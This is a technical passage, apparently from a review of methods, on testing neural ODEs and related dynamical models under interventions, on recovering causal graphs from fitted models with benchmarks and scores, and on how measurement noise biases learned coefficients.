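A model with a latent state may have no single coordinate for the variable a tester wants to hold fixed. If one latent coordinate is the sum of hares and lynx and the other is their difference, fixing either one constrains both populations. The tester could still work out which combination to fix in this case, but a neural network's decoder may give the same number of lynx for many latent states, with no rule for choosing between them. The model in Lagemann, Lagemann and Mukherjee (2023), *Learning Latent Dynamics via Invariant Decomposition and (Spatio-)Temporal Transformers*, compresses recordings into a latent state with fewer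 dimensions than there are measured variables. It handles new system interventions by learning from a few examples of them, so testing it on those interventions is a test of adaptation.

### Scoring the response

Small errors in a dependency can produce large errors under a hold. Take the prey equation

x′ = 1.5x − βxy

with a true β of 1, and hold the predators y at 1. The prey then grow at a rate of 0.5, and a population of 1 reaches 148 by t = 10. If a model has learned β = 1.05, its growth rate is 0.45 and its forecast is 90, which is 39% too low. At t = 1 the same model is only 5% too low. The error in the final value therefore depends mostly on how long the test runs, while the error in the growth rate is 10% throughout. The tester can estimate the growth rate as the slope of ln x.

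The tester should score the direction of the response separately. With the predators held at 1.45, the true prey population grows at a rate of 0.05, but the model's shrinks at about 0.02. The model predicts the wrong direction whenever the predators are held between 1.43 and 1.5, so the tester should include values close to the point where the true response changes sign.

A treatment rule can hide the same error. If a gamekeeper adjusts the number of predators to keep the prey constant, the prey forecast is perfect with either value of β. The difference appears only in the number of predators required, which is 1.5 in the true system and 1.43 in the model. Closed-loop tests therefore need to score the treatments as well as the outcomes.

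Long holds can also make it hard to tell why a forecast fails. A prey population of 148 may be far beyond anything in the training data, so a poor forecast there could come from the unfamiliar prey numbers rather than from a wrong dependence on predators. Computing the growth rate only while x stays within its training range helps to separate these two causes.

The held variable should not count towards the average, since its value is known. Of the remaining variables, those that depend on it, directly or through others, should change by the right amount, and the rest should not change at all. The difference between the model's forecasts with and without the intervention shows how much each variable changes.

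### Two tests of models trained on undisturbed data

Aliee and colleagues trained neural ODEs on simulated recordings without interventions, then imposed interventions on the fitted models. The models received no data from after the intervention began. In a linear system of three variables, one intervention held the first variable at 0.4 and another multiplied one of its coefficients by eight. The model predicted how the changed coefficient affected the first and third variables. Its forecast for the second variable, which does not depend on the first, correctly stayed the same under both interventions.

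In the predator–prey system, they held each population at 1 in turn. The model correctly predicted whether the other population would grow or decay exponentially, but its values drifted away from the true ones, as in the example with β. The evidence is a set of plots from one linear system and one predator–prey system, without error figures. It shows that the training data can be enough to predict the effects of interventions in a favourable case, but it doesn't show how often this is true.

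A tester can change a coefficient in a linear network because multiplying the network's weights together gives the coefficients of the equations. In an ordinary nonlinear network, no single number corresponds to a coefficient, so a tester can hold a variable fixed but can't intervene on the system by changing a coefficient.

Viswanath, Ketonis and colleagues (2026), in *BrainDyn*, tested a temporary hold on much larger systems. They simulated 1,000 networks, each with 100 neurons and 400 directed connections, and silenced one random neuron in each network for 240 to 400 milliseconds. Their model, BrainDyn, summarises each neuron's recent activity, passes the summaries along the connections, and forecasts from the result with a neural ODE. They trained it and the models they compared it with only on undisturbed activity.

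At test time, the models received 32 time bins of 10 milliseconds each. Three of these fell at or after the start of the silence, so the input included about 30 milliseconds of the response. Viswanath and colleagues describe no step that holds the silenced neuron at zero inside the model. Their test measures how well a model continues from a disturbed history. This is easier to arrange than a test of how well a model predicts the effect of an intervention specified in advance, but it does not measure that ability.

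Over the next eight bins, BrainDyn had a mean squared error of 0.665, compared with 0.720 for the best competitor and about 1.19 for most of the others. In a forecast window that started 33 bins after the context, its error was 1.020, compared with 1.051. The researchers rescaled each neuron's activity to a variance of 1 in the training data, so a constant forecast would have an error of about 1 on ordinary activity. A constant forecast's error may be somewhat higher on the disturbed windows, but the models' forecasts still show little skill at the longer horizon. By then, the silence may also have ended without any signal to the model.

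The score is an average over all 100 neurons, but a silenced neuron has only four outgoing connections on average, so most of the score comes from neurons that the silencing affects indirectly or not at all. The paper doesn't report errors for undisturbed runs of the same networks, so readers can't tell how much the silencing reduced accuracy. Viswanath and colleagues saved both versions of every run, and predicting the difference between them would be a more direct test.

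The researchers smoothed the spike counts with a Gaussian kernel two bins wide. If the kernel was symmetric, as is usual, the last bins of the context contained some of the activity the models had to forecast. Smoothing with only past values would avoid this.

BrainDyn's design would also make it difficult to hold a neuron's value properly. The model computes the messages between neurons once, from the context, and keeps them fixed while it forecasts the next eight bins, so resetting a neuron during those bins can't affect any other neuron until the window moves on.

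### Learning from treatment records

Hospitals record many interventions, but doctors choose them based on the patient's condition. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Without treatment, the next day's symptom score is 30 for a severe case and 10 for a mild one. Treatment lowers either score by 5.

In the records, treated patients average 23 and untreated patients average 12. A model without severity as an input can forecast both groups correctly, but comparing its forecasts would suggest that treatment raises the score by 11. Treatment actually lowers the average by 5, from 20 if nobody received it to 15 if everyone did. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, like the hidden driver in the earlier example.

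If the records include severity, comparing patients of equal severity gives the treatment's correct effect, provided that doctors treated some patients and not others at each level. The problem is harder when treatment is repeated over time, because today's treatment changes tomorrow's severity, which affects tomorrow's treatment.

Wendland, Freitag and Kschischo (2026), in *Observable Neural ODEs for Identifiable Causal Forecasting in Continuous Time*, address the case in which part of the patient's condition is never measured. They prove that the records determine the effect of a new treatment plan if several assumptions hold. The important ones are:

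- Doctors sometimes gave the treatments in question to patients with the relevant history (positivity).
- The history of treatments and measurements determines the hidden state uniquely (observability).
- The present state and the treatments from then on determine how the state evolves.
- Any other hidden influence on both treatment and measurement is independent from one moment to the next.

The forecast for a plan a then has three parts:

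p(y_later | plan a) = ∫∫ p(z_now | history) p(z_later | z_now, a) p(y_later | z_later) dz_now dz_later

The model infers the present state z from the history, evolves it under the new plan, and converts the result into a measurement y. To make the state recoverable, Wendland and colleagues restrict the form of the neural ODE. With two blocks of hidden variables, it is

dz₁/dt = z₂ + φ₁(z₁, a)

dz₂/dt = φ₂(z₁, z₂, a)

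y = z₁

where φ₁ and φ₂ are neural networks. The measurement gives z₁, and subtracting φ₁ from its rate of change gives z₂. This guarantees that the model's state is recoverable from ideal measurements, but it can't guarantee the same for the patient. The independence assumption is also demanding. If a doctor notices pain that nobody records, and the pain lasts for days, it will influence several treatments and measurements in a row. Wendland and colleagues give a more general formula for such cases, but their model doesn't implement it.

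The test used simulated cancer patients, whose treatment depended on recent tumour volume. The table gives the average effect of five treatment plans on tumour volume, relative to a baseline plan. The plain neural ODE is the same model without the restricted form.

| Plan | True effect | Observable Neural ODE | Plain neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.526 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.177 | −0.526 |
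| 3 | 0.011 | 0.183 | −0.526 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.177 | −0.526 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.177 | −0.526 |

The restricted form reduced the average error from 0.529 to 0.172. But neither model is useful by this measure, because the true effects are so small that predicting zero for every plan would have given an average error of only 0.007.

The observable model does better on the differences between plans. The true tumour size is 0.021 larger under plan 3 than under plan 1, and the model predicts a difference of 0.020. It also ranks the plans correctly. The plain model gives the same estimate for all five plans. The estimated effects equal the true effects plus the model's forecast bias, which implies that Wendland and colleagues subtracted the true baseline outcome from the model's forecasts. Subtracting the model's own forecast for the baseline plan might have removed most of the constant error.

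Ordinary forecasts would have revealed this only at some horizons. The plain model's error was about ten times larger than the other model's one treatment cycle ahead, but six cycles ahead the two predicted tumour volume under the recorded treatments almost equally well, with errors of 0.21 and 0.22.

The pattern was reversed on simulated outcomes for real sepsis patients. The true effects ranged from −3.9 to −5.8, but the observable model predicted values between −3.8 and −3.9 for all five. It predicted the right direction but hardly distinguished the plans. The plain model predicted the wrong direction for one of them. For real outcomes, Wendland and colleagues could report only forecast errors, including those at a second hospital, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same patients under another plan.

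### Where the true response comes from

A simulator can run the same system with and without an intervention. If the system has random disturbances, the tester must decide whether the two runs share them. Runs that share disturbances are identical until the intervention begins, so the later difference is its effect on that particular run. Thumm and Chen call this version counterfactual. In the version they call interventional, the disturbances are separate, so the runs differ even before the intervention and its effect shows only in averages over many pairs. Sharing saves a great deal of computation. With separate disturbances, it takes about 800 pairs to measure an effect one tenth the size of a variable's standard deviation with a standard error half as large as the effect.

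Thumm and Chen's generator, CausalTimePrior, produces pairs with separate disturbances from randomly constructed systems of 3 to 10 variables. They trained a small recurrent network on 100,000 of these systems. The network takes an undisturbed series from a new system and a description of the intervention, and predicts one variable's value at one later time.

On 1,000 new systems, the network predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70.4% of cases, compared with 93.7% for a linear model fitted separately to each series and 60.4% for forecasting the mean. Thumm and Chen present the network as a proof of concept and describe one case in which it correctly did not follow a misleading correlation, while the linear model's error was 177 times larger. However, the network was more accurate than the linear model on only 45% of all 157 questions about variables that the intervention could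 not affect.

More than half of the questions concerned the variable under intervention. When the intervention holds that variable fixed, the correct answer during the hold is the value given in the description. Yet scoring these questions separately revealed that the network's squared error on them was 1.41 times that of forecasting the average.

Laboratory rigs provide real measurements with known causes. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled devices. One is a wind tunnel with two fans, a hatch and several barometers, and the other is a light tunnel with a coloured light source, rotating polarisers and light sensors. The computer can set 21 of the wind tunnel's 32 variables and 32 of the light tunnel's 41 numerical and categorical variables. Gamella and colleagues used physical knowledge and randomised experiments to establish which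 variables affect which.

In one of their tests, linear models predicted a light sensor's reading. Under training conditions, models with extra, non-causal inputs were more accurate than a model that used only the causes, the three colour settings. When an intervention changed the extra inputs, the models that used them became less accurate, and the model with only the causes was the most stable. The models predicted single readings, not a trajectory, but the rigs also record time series, such as the pressure after a short burst from a fan.

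Holding a variable constant on a physical rig also differs from doing so in a model's equations. The rig's computer can set a fan's power directly, but not the air pressure. In a special mode, it keeps the pressure constant by continually adjusting both fans, which also changes their speed, current and noise. Replacing the pressure equation in a model leaves the fans unchanged. For a fair comparison, the tester should give the model the recorded fan settings or add the rig's control rule to it.

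Recordings from this mode are poor training data for learning what the fans do. If the control works perfectly, fan power varies while pressure stays the same, so a model trained on these recordings could predict that changing fan power has no effect on pressure.

The list of known causes in these chambers is incomplete. Outside air pressure affects all the barometers at once, and the experiments may not have detected weak effects. Gamella and colleagues recommend the chambers as a basic check, since success there may not carry over to more complex systems.

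In biology, the closest equivalent to a hold is a gene knock-out. The cell usually lacks the gene from the start of the recording, so the data contain no onset from which to forecast. The tester has to set the gene's activity to zero in the starting state and compare whole trajectories. Cells may also compensate by changing how other genes behave, in which case the knock-out alters more than one equation. A model could then fail on knock-out data either because it has the wrong dependencies or because the experiment was not a pure intervention on a variable.

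### Training across several experiments

The most direct remedy for poor intervention forecasts is to include interventions in the training data. The test must then use interventions that were left out of training. If the training data include runs with the lynx population fixed at 5 and at 15, a test at 10 measures interpolation, a test at 25 measures extrapolation, and fixing the hare population instead tests an intervention on a new variable. A good score on one of these tests is weak evidence of a good score on the others.

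Pfister, Bauer and Peters (2018), in *Learning stable and predictive structures in kinetic systems*, use experiments that may differ in unknown ways. They assume that the equation for one target variable stays the same in all of them, and search for a short equation that fits this description. Each candidate goes through the following steps:

1. Leave out one experiment and fit the candidate's coefficients to the others.
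2. Use the fitted equation to predict the target's rate of change in the experiment left out.
3. Draw a smooth curve through the target's measurements there, and a second curve that must also have the predicted slopes.
4. Compare the squared residuals of the two curves, RSS_A for the free curve and RSS_B for the constrained one.

The score is the average of (RSS_B − RSS_A)/RSS_A over all recordings. If forcing the slopes raises the sum of squared residuals from 2 to 3, that recording contributes 0.5. A candidate scores badly if it fits poorly or if its coefficients would have to change between experiments.

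Pfister and colleagues applied the method to a metabolic network with 411 possible predictors, measured at 11 times under five conditions. An ordinary least-squares model with ten terms fitted the data better than their model, with an error of 0.83 compared with 0.96. When they fitted the coefficients on four conditions and predicted the fifth, their model did better, with an error of 1.41 compared with 2.95. A least-squares model with only three terms had an error of 3.45 on this test, so simplicity alone does not explain their model's advantage.

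In this comparison, all five conditions had already influenced the choice of terms for every method, so the fifth was not fully new. The method also models only the target and takes the other variables' measurements as given. To forecast an intervention's effect before carrying it out, a user would also need to model how those variables respond.

The main assumption fails if an intervention acts on the target, because the target's equation then changes. The assumption can also hold for the wrong equation if two variables vary together in all the experiments. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that a finite number of experiments provides only limited variety. In the metabolic data, five conditions are few for choosing among the 84,255 possible pairs of predictors, let alone larger sets.

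## Checking which variables the model depends on

Some systems allow no interventions. For example, nobody can hold the surface of the Pacific at a chosen temperature or repeat a recording made twenty years ago. A tester can still find out which variables a fitted model uses and compare them with what engineers, biologists or physicists already know about the system.

### From derivatives to a graph

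The partial derivative ∂f_i/∂x_j gives the change in the predicted rate of variable i when variable j changes slightly and everything else stays the same. Standard software computes it exactly for any neural ODE. Aliee and colleagues add up its absolute values at all the observation times and record a link from j to i if the total exceeds a threshold. The total grows with the number of observations, so an average is easier to compare between datasets. The procedure is then:

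1. Compute the matrix of derivatives at many states along the trajectories.
2. Multiply each entry by s_j/s_i, where s is a variable's standard deviation in the training data, so that units no longer matter.
3. Average the absolute values over the states.
4. Record a link wherever the average exceeds the threshold.
5. Compare these links with the known ones, and count how many are missing, false or reversed.

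When a model learns the map from one measurement to the next, its derivatives also include indirect effects, and a long interval between measurements can make a variable depend on others that don't appear in its equation.

The hare and lynx equations show why the second step matters. The lynx affect the hares' growth through the derivative −0.1H, and the hares affect the lynx's growth through 0.02L. Over any complete loop the populations average 25 hares and 10 lynx, which gives these average sizes:

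| Link | Hares counted singly | Hares counted in hundreds | After scaling (small loops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx to hares | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.71 |
| Hares to lynx | 0.2 | 20 | 0.71 |

A threshold of 0.5 keeps the first link and deletes the second if hares are counted singly, but does the opposite if they are counted in hundreds. After scaling, the two links are equally strong.

Even after scaling, whether a dependence passes the threshold can depend on how widely the recorded populations vary. The hares' growth also depends on the number of hares, with derivative 1 − 0.1L. This derivative is positive when lynx are scarce and negative when they are common. It averages exactly zero over a full loop, which is why the third step uses absolute values. But if the lynx population only moves between 9 and 11, the average absolute value is only 0.06. A threshold of 0.1 would then remove the hares'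 effect on their own growth, although the same threshold would keep it if the recording covered a wider loop.

Aliee and colleagues found that the choice of threshold made little difference once they had normalised the data. A tester can check whether the threshold matters by plotting the number of links against it and looking for a wide range over which the links stay the same. Picking the threshold whose links best match the known graph is another form of oracle selection.

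### What the derivatives leave open

The derivatives describe the model, but the recording may not determine them. A trajectory shows how the rates change only along its direction of travel. In the two-variable example, the procedure would therefore correctly report the links in the true system, the swapped model and the even split, but give no reason to prefer any of them. With ten variables, there are 100 derivatives at each state, and one trajectory through that state fixes only ten combinations of them. The remaining combinations depend on nearby data, the form of the model and any penalty used in training.

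For linear systems, a tester can check the recording itself before looking at any model. Casolo and colleagues use a measure from earlier work by Qiu and colleagues. It starts from the matrix

Σ_ij = ∫ x_i(t) x_j(t) dt

and takes its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. If the matrix has no inverse, the condition number is infinite and the trajectory can't identify the system. The decaying trajectory from (1, 1) fails in this way. Adding up the matrices for the trajectories from (1, 1) and (1, 0) gives a condition number of about 7, so the pair is informative. Measurement noise makes any condition number finite, and units affect it too, so the variables again need scaling first.

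Casolo and colleagues then fitted SINDy and neural ODEs to random linear systems and kept only the fits that reproduced the recorded trajectory well. Even in these fits, the recovered graphs were less accurate when the true system was sparser. According to their theory, large systems of n variables become prone to this problem when the average number of links into each variable falls below about ln(n). For the 1,222 genes in a regulatory network of the bacterium *E. coli*, the threshold is about seven links per gene, and the known network has roughly one.

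A second gap concerns states outside the training data. Suppose the true equation is

x1′ = −x1 − max(0, x2 − 3)

and x2 never exceeded 3 in the recording. The derivative with respect to x2 is then zero at every recorded state, yet holding x2 at 5 lowers the rate of x1 by 2. Derivatives along a trajectory can therefore prove that a model uses a link, but they can't prove that it never does.

*Sparsity in Continuous-Depth Neural Networks*, by Aliee, Richter and colleagues, uses a stricter check for ordinary layered networks. It replaces every weight with its absolute value and multiplies the layers' weight matrices together. A zero in the product means that no path leads from the corresponding input to the corresponding output, so the output can't depend on that input at any state. A nonzero entry doesn't prove that the output depends on the input, because separate paths may cancel.

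If the tester knows which intervention a user has in mind, it makes sense to also compute the derivatives at the states that intervention would produce, and to do so for several retrained models. Where the models disagree, the data do not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data do determine it, because a shared penalty can lead every model to the same wrong graph, as when a penalty on squared weights leads them all to the even split.

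*Causal Discovery from Heteroscedastic Stochastic Dynamical Systems under Imperfect Physical Models* (Chen, Shi and Yue, 2026) studies stochastic systems in which one variable changes the size of the random disturbances to another. Such a link may not appear in the vector field, which gives the average rate of change, so the tester has to differentiate the learned noise term as well as the vector field.

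### Scoring the graph

A missing link is one that the system has and the model lacks, and a false link is the opposite. If the system has a link from A to B but the model has one from B to A, comparing the two matrices entry by entry gives two errors. The structural Hamming distance usually counts this reversal as one error. A report should give the numbers of missing, false and reversed links separately, and say whether they include links from a variable to itself.

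Aliee and colleagues divide the structural Hamming distance by the number of possible links and subtract the result from 1, so a score of 1 means the learned graph matches the true one exactly. The next table gives their scores for random linear systems. A link counts as present if the absolute value of its coefficient exceeds 0.05. They removed observations at random, and the noise is the standard deviation of the measurement error.

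| Variables | Noise | None dropped | 20% dropped | 50% dropped | 70% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Losing most of the observations does little harm without noise, but with noise it does much more harm to the smaller systems. With ten variables and 70% of the observations dropped, the method reported 60% of the true links but also 49% of the possible links that don't exist, which is close to guessing.

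The larger systems seem to withstand noise much better mostly because of how the score is calculated. For 50 variables, it stays near 0.86 however many observations are missing. Aliee and colleagues report the share of true links found and the share of absent links correctly left out, which together imply that only about 10% to 16% of the possible links exist in these systems, so a graph with no links would score between 0.84 and 0.90. With noise of 0.1, the method found between 59% and 68% of the true links, and nearly half of the links it reported were false. Aliee and colleagues also set the sparsity penalty ten times higher for 50 variables than for 10 or 20, which favours leaving links out.

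Casolo and colleagues found the same problem with SINDy. SINDy's Hamming distance was unexpectedly low on small, very sparse systems because it sets small coefficients to zero, and most of the true coefficients were zero. Every table of this kind needs the score of an empty graph as a baseline.

Two other common scores, AUROC and AUPRC, need no threshold because they use a ranking of all possible links from strongest to weakest. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true link ranks above a randomly chosen absent one, so random guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC averages the precision, the share of reported links that are true, as the list gets longer. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of possible links that are real. Suppose 10 of 100 possible links are real and a method ranks ten false links first, followed by the ten real ones. Its AUROC is 0.89, which looks good, but its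 AUPRC is only 0.33.

### Graph recovery on larger benchmarks

*CausalDynamics* (Herdeanu, Buch and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 5,342 known graphs in three tiers. The first has 585 graphs from 59 chaotic systems of three variables each. The second has 4,745 graphs that connect 3, 5 or 10 units, with chaotic systems or sine waves driving the units at the top. The third has 12 graphs from two simplified climate models. Most graphs come with ten trajectories of 1,000 steps.

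The comparison covered seven methods that infer a graph from time series. PCMCI+ and F-PCMCI test whether two variables remain related once others are taken into account. VARLiNGAM and DYNOTEARS fit linear equations, and TSCI compares the shapes of attractors reconstructed by delay embedding. Neural Granger causality and CUTS+ are neural forecasters. The first penalises the inputs its network uses and reads the graph from those that remain, and the second uses a graph neural network.

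| Method | Simple, AUROC | Coupled, AUROC | Coupled, AUPRC | Coupled with a hidden driver, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCMCI+ | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| F-PCMCI | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| VARLiNGAM | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| TSCI | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Neural Granger | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| CUTS+ | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

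On the simple systems, no method was clearly better than chance, even with only three variables and no noise. Several did better on the coupled systems, but a hidden driver removed most of their advantage. Adding noise lowered TSCI's AUROC on the coupled systems from 0.69 to 0.52 but hardly changed that of PCMCI+.

The neural methods scored almost exactly 0.50 in nearly every experiment. A method that gives every link the same score would get 0.50, and Herdeanu and colleagues observe that the methods they tested tended to predict dense graphs. Better tuning or a different way of reading the graph might therefore help.

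The coupled tier is also an imperfect substitute for a learned vector field, because each lower unit is a random linear mixture of its parents' values, so the links between units are not terms in a differential equation. Herdeanu and colleagues report the highest scores for the climate models, but an AUPRC of 0.81 there is no better than guessing, since about four fifths of the possible links seem to exist. On the El Niño model, every method's AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.51.

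Real recordings with a known causal graph are rare, and some of the best come from rivers. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) contains five years of measurements at 15-minute intervals from 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. Water flows downstream, so the river map gives the causal graph. Rain that falls on several rivers at once acts as a hidden driver.

One of Stein and colleagues' baselines ignores the dynamics. It compares the average flow at two stations and draws the link from the smaller to the larger, because big rivers don't normally flow into small ones. A second baseline uses the time lag at which two series are most strongly correlated. Stein and colleagues found that such simple strategies could be robust where many causal-discovery methods performed poorly. A method that receives flows in cubic metres per second might therefore succeed by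 using the rivers' sizes. Rescaling every series to the same mean and spread removes this information, so a tester should run the method with and without rescaling.

Simulated data can have a similar flaw, because variables further down a chain of causes often vary more. Herdeanu and colleagues checked for this by standardising their coupled systems, and the scores hardly changed.

### A causal readout that failed its controls

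In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) trained Mamba, a network that carries a hidden state from step to step, solely to predict the next values of several time series. They multiplied its output weights by its input weights and took absolute values, which gave a matrix that initially seemed to match the true causal graph. Training data from interventions seemed to improve the match further, with p-values below 0.00001 in all 12 settings.

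Five controls overturned these claims:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace Mamba with a linear model of the same capacity | The linear model matched or beat it on all six simulated datasets |
| Compare with tuned linear regressions, mainly Lasso, which penalises absolute weights | Mamba's readout gave the better graph in 6 of 48 cases and the better forecast in none |
| Test on Lorenz-96 with ten variables | AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.99 for PCMCI, a conditional-independence method |
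| Match the amount of data, then use true holds | The gain from interventions shrank to between 0.03 and 0.05, and with holds the advantage over Lasso averaged 0.002 |
| Apply the same protocol to a classical Granger test | The remaining gain appeared there too, and reached 0.095 with 30 variables |

The fourth control exposed two problems. The runs with interventions contained more data in total, which explained about 60% of the apparent benefit. The interventions also replaced a variable with fresh random values at every step instead of holding it constant. Repeating the original experiment with 20 random seeds had made the result look more certain without revealing either problem.

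The known graph needs checking as well. Lade and colleagues first counted links in both directions between El Niño and the Southern Oscillation Index as true, although in their data the two series are the same physical signal with opposite signs. With those links included, the Granger test ranked first of six methods on the climate data, with an AUROC of 0.82. After they corrected the graph, it ranked last, with 0.61. The corrected graph has only three links, so neither ranking is strong evidence. The original graph had six links, although the paper describes removing only two.

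Three narrower findings still held. In one setting, with 20 variables, 300 time steps and mild nonlinearity, the readout beat the best linear method by 0.12 on average. It also gained about 0.07 more than Lasso from extra undisturbed data, and it was more robust when random values replaced some of the measurements.

The result is stronger evidence against this readout than against the general idea of inferring dependencies from a forecaster. Multiplying the first and last matrices ignores everything the network computes between them, whereas derivatives would take those computations into account. The networks also forecast poorly in the comparison with Lasso, so it provides little evidence about what a very accurate network would contain.

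### Whether removing inputs improves forecasts

If spurious dependencies cause failures under shift, a model trained to use fewer inputs should forecast better under shift. To test this, the 2022 sparsity study distinguishes weight sparsity, where many of the network's weights are zero, from feature sparsity, where each output depends on few inputs. A network can have weight sparsity without feature sparsity, because the remaining weights may still connect every input to every output.

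The study's method, PathReg, attaches a gate to each weight and penalises the probability that any complete path from an input to an output stays open. The table compares it with three other neural ODEs on a simulated linear system. Errors are mean squared errors in thousandths. The extrapolation continues the same trajectory past the training window (level 1).

| Method | Training error | Extrapolation error | Input–output links removed |
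|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.13 | 3.2 | 48% |
| Penalty on the number of weights | 19 | 33 | 0% |
| Penalty on the strength of links | 0.066 | 0.41 | 75.5% |
| PathReg | 0.063 | 0.39 | 75.5% |

Removing links cut the extrapolation error to about an eighth but only halved the training error, so most of the improvement was specific to extrapolation. Removing weights increased the extrapolation error tenfold, but that model had failed to fit the training data, so this is not a fair test of weight sparsity.

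On recordings of people walking, waving and playing golf, with 93 coordinates each, every penalty improved the forecasts beyond the training window, but only PathReg and the penalty on link strength gave sensible links between the body's joints. The penalty on weights left the spurious links in place, so the better forecasts were not evidence of a better graph.

The study got different results on gene-expression data from human bone marrow, where it trained models on one batch of cells and tested them on four others. Here PathReg and the penalty on weights removed links between genes that don't regulate each other, but the penalty on link strength did not. PathReg was the only method that worked on both kinds of data, although its developers ran the comparison. None of these experiments held a variable fixed.

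### From a correct graph to a correct forecast

A correct graph guarantees that holding a variable fixed won't change the model's forecast for any variable that doesn't depend on it, directly or through others, just as it wouldn't change those variables in the real system. For a gene knock-out in a large network, this guarantee may cover most of the genes.

The graph doesn't give the size or sign of the change in the variables that respond. The earlier predator–prey model with a slightly wrong β has a perfect graph, yet it can predict that the prey population shrinks under a hold that actually makes it grow. A graph found on the training states also doesn't guarantee that the model has the right function at the states an intervention produces.

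A model with a false link can forecast an intervention better than one with the right graph. Suppose the true equation is x1′ = −x1, x1 starts at 1, and an intervention holds x2 at 5. After two time units, the true value of x1 is 0.14. A model with a weak false link, x1′ = −x1 − 0.01x2, predicts 0.09, while a model with the correct graph but half the decay rate predicts 0.37. A tester can therefore multiply a doubtful link's coefficient by the size of the planned change before deciding how much the link matters.

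The reverse inference is safer. If a model uses a strong false link, its forecast will be wrong when the variable at the start of that link is held fixed, even if the link improves ordinary forecasts by standing in for a hidden driver. If one experiment later becomes possible, the best choice is often the hold that makes the candidate models' forecasts differ most.

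## Testing under noise

Measurement errors can give a model false links, and they can also spoil the forecasts of a model that has none. A tester who adds noise "to the data" and sees the score fall can't tell which has happened. Three separate tests avoid this:

| Test | Where the noise enters | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy training data | The recordings used for fitting, while test inputs stay clean | Whether the method learns the wrong equations |
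| Noisy test inputs | The starting state or context, while training data stay clean | How much accuracy the model loses beyond what any model would lose |
| Process noise | The system itself, in training and test | Whether the model predicts the right range of outcomes |

### How noise shrinks a coefficient

Suppose a variable's true rate of change is y = bx, but the instrument records x + e, where e is independent noise with variance σ². Least squares estimates b by dividing the covariance of the recorded input and y by the variance of the recorded input. The noise has no relation to y, so it leaves the covariance unchanged, but it adds to the variance:

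estimated b = b × var(x) / (var(x) + σ²)

If x has a variance of 1 and the noise in x has a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate converges to 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8 of the true value as more data is added. Independent noise in y makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Fung (2025), in *Overcoming error-in-variable problem in data-driven model discovery by orthogonal distance regression*, points out that regressions like SINDy's assume all the noise is in the rates of change, although the measurement errors are in the states.

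A correlated variable can then take up the missing effect. Let y depend only on x1, with b = 1, and let x2 be a second variable with the same variance and a correlation of 0.9 with x1. With unlimited data, least squares gives these weights:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 on both variables | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 on x1 only | 0.43 | 0.51 |

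In the last row, the spurious dependency is stronger than the real one because the clean x2 tracks x1 better than the noisy measurement of x1 does. No threshold could therefore remove the spurious dependency and keep the real one. A dependency that gets stronger as the tester adds noise is suspect for this reason.

Even slight shrinkage matters in models that learn the map from one measurement to the next, because it acts at every step. If the noise is 10% of a variable's standard deviation, each step multiplies the variable by 1/1.01, or about 0.99. With 100 steps per time unit, a variable that should hardly change would fall to 0.37 of its value in one time unit. Estimating a rate from the difference between the present measurement and the next causes the same problem, because the error in the present measurement enters both the state and the rate. A central difference avoids this by using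 the measurements before and after the present one.

Noise adds a further bias to nonlinear terms. On average, the square of a noisy measurement is too large by σ², and its cube is too large by 3σ²x. With σ = 0.5, the recorded cube of the ball's position contains an extra 0.75x on average, which can distort the regression's estimate of the linear part of the force.

### Weak-form fitting

Rates of change are hard to estimate from noisy data. Dividing the difference between two measurements by the time step also divides their errors by it. The variance of the estimated rate therefore grows as σ²/Δt², as *Weak-Form Recovery of Stochastic Generators* (2026) notes, so measuring more often makes each estimate worse.

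Weak-form fitting avoids the derivative. The modeller picks a smooth test function φ(t) that is zero at both ends of a short time window, multiplies both sides of dx/dt = f(x) by it, and integrates over the window. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the data to φ:

−∫ x(t) φ′(t) dt = ∫ f(x(t)) φ(t) dt

The modeller knows φ′ exactly, so the noisy measurements appear only inside integrals, where many of their errors cancel. Each position of the window along the recording gives one equation. Weak SINDy solves these equations for the coefficients by sparse regression. A neural ODE can instead be trained by minimising the difference between the two sides of each equation, without running a solver.

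*A Weak Penalty Neural ODE for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (Li, Harlim and colleagues, 2025) uses φ = (1 − s²)⁸, where s runs from −1 to 1 across a window of 50 steps of 0.01 time units. With these settings, noise of standard deviation σ causes an error of about 2.6σ in the window's average rate of change, compared with 71σ for a central difference. The averaging also cuts the noise variance in a linear input by a factor of about 21. In the first example, this would raise the estimate from 0.8 to 0.99 of the true value if x changes little within the window.

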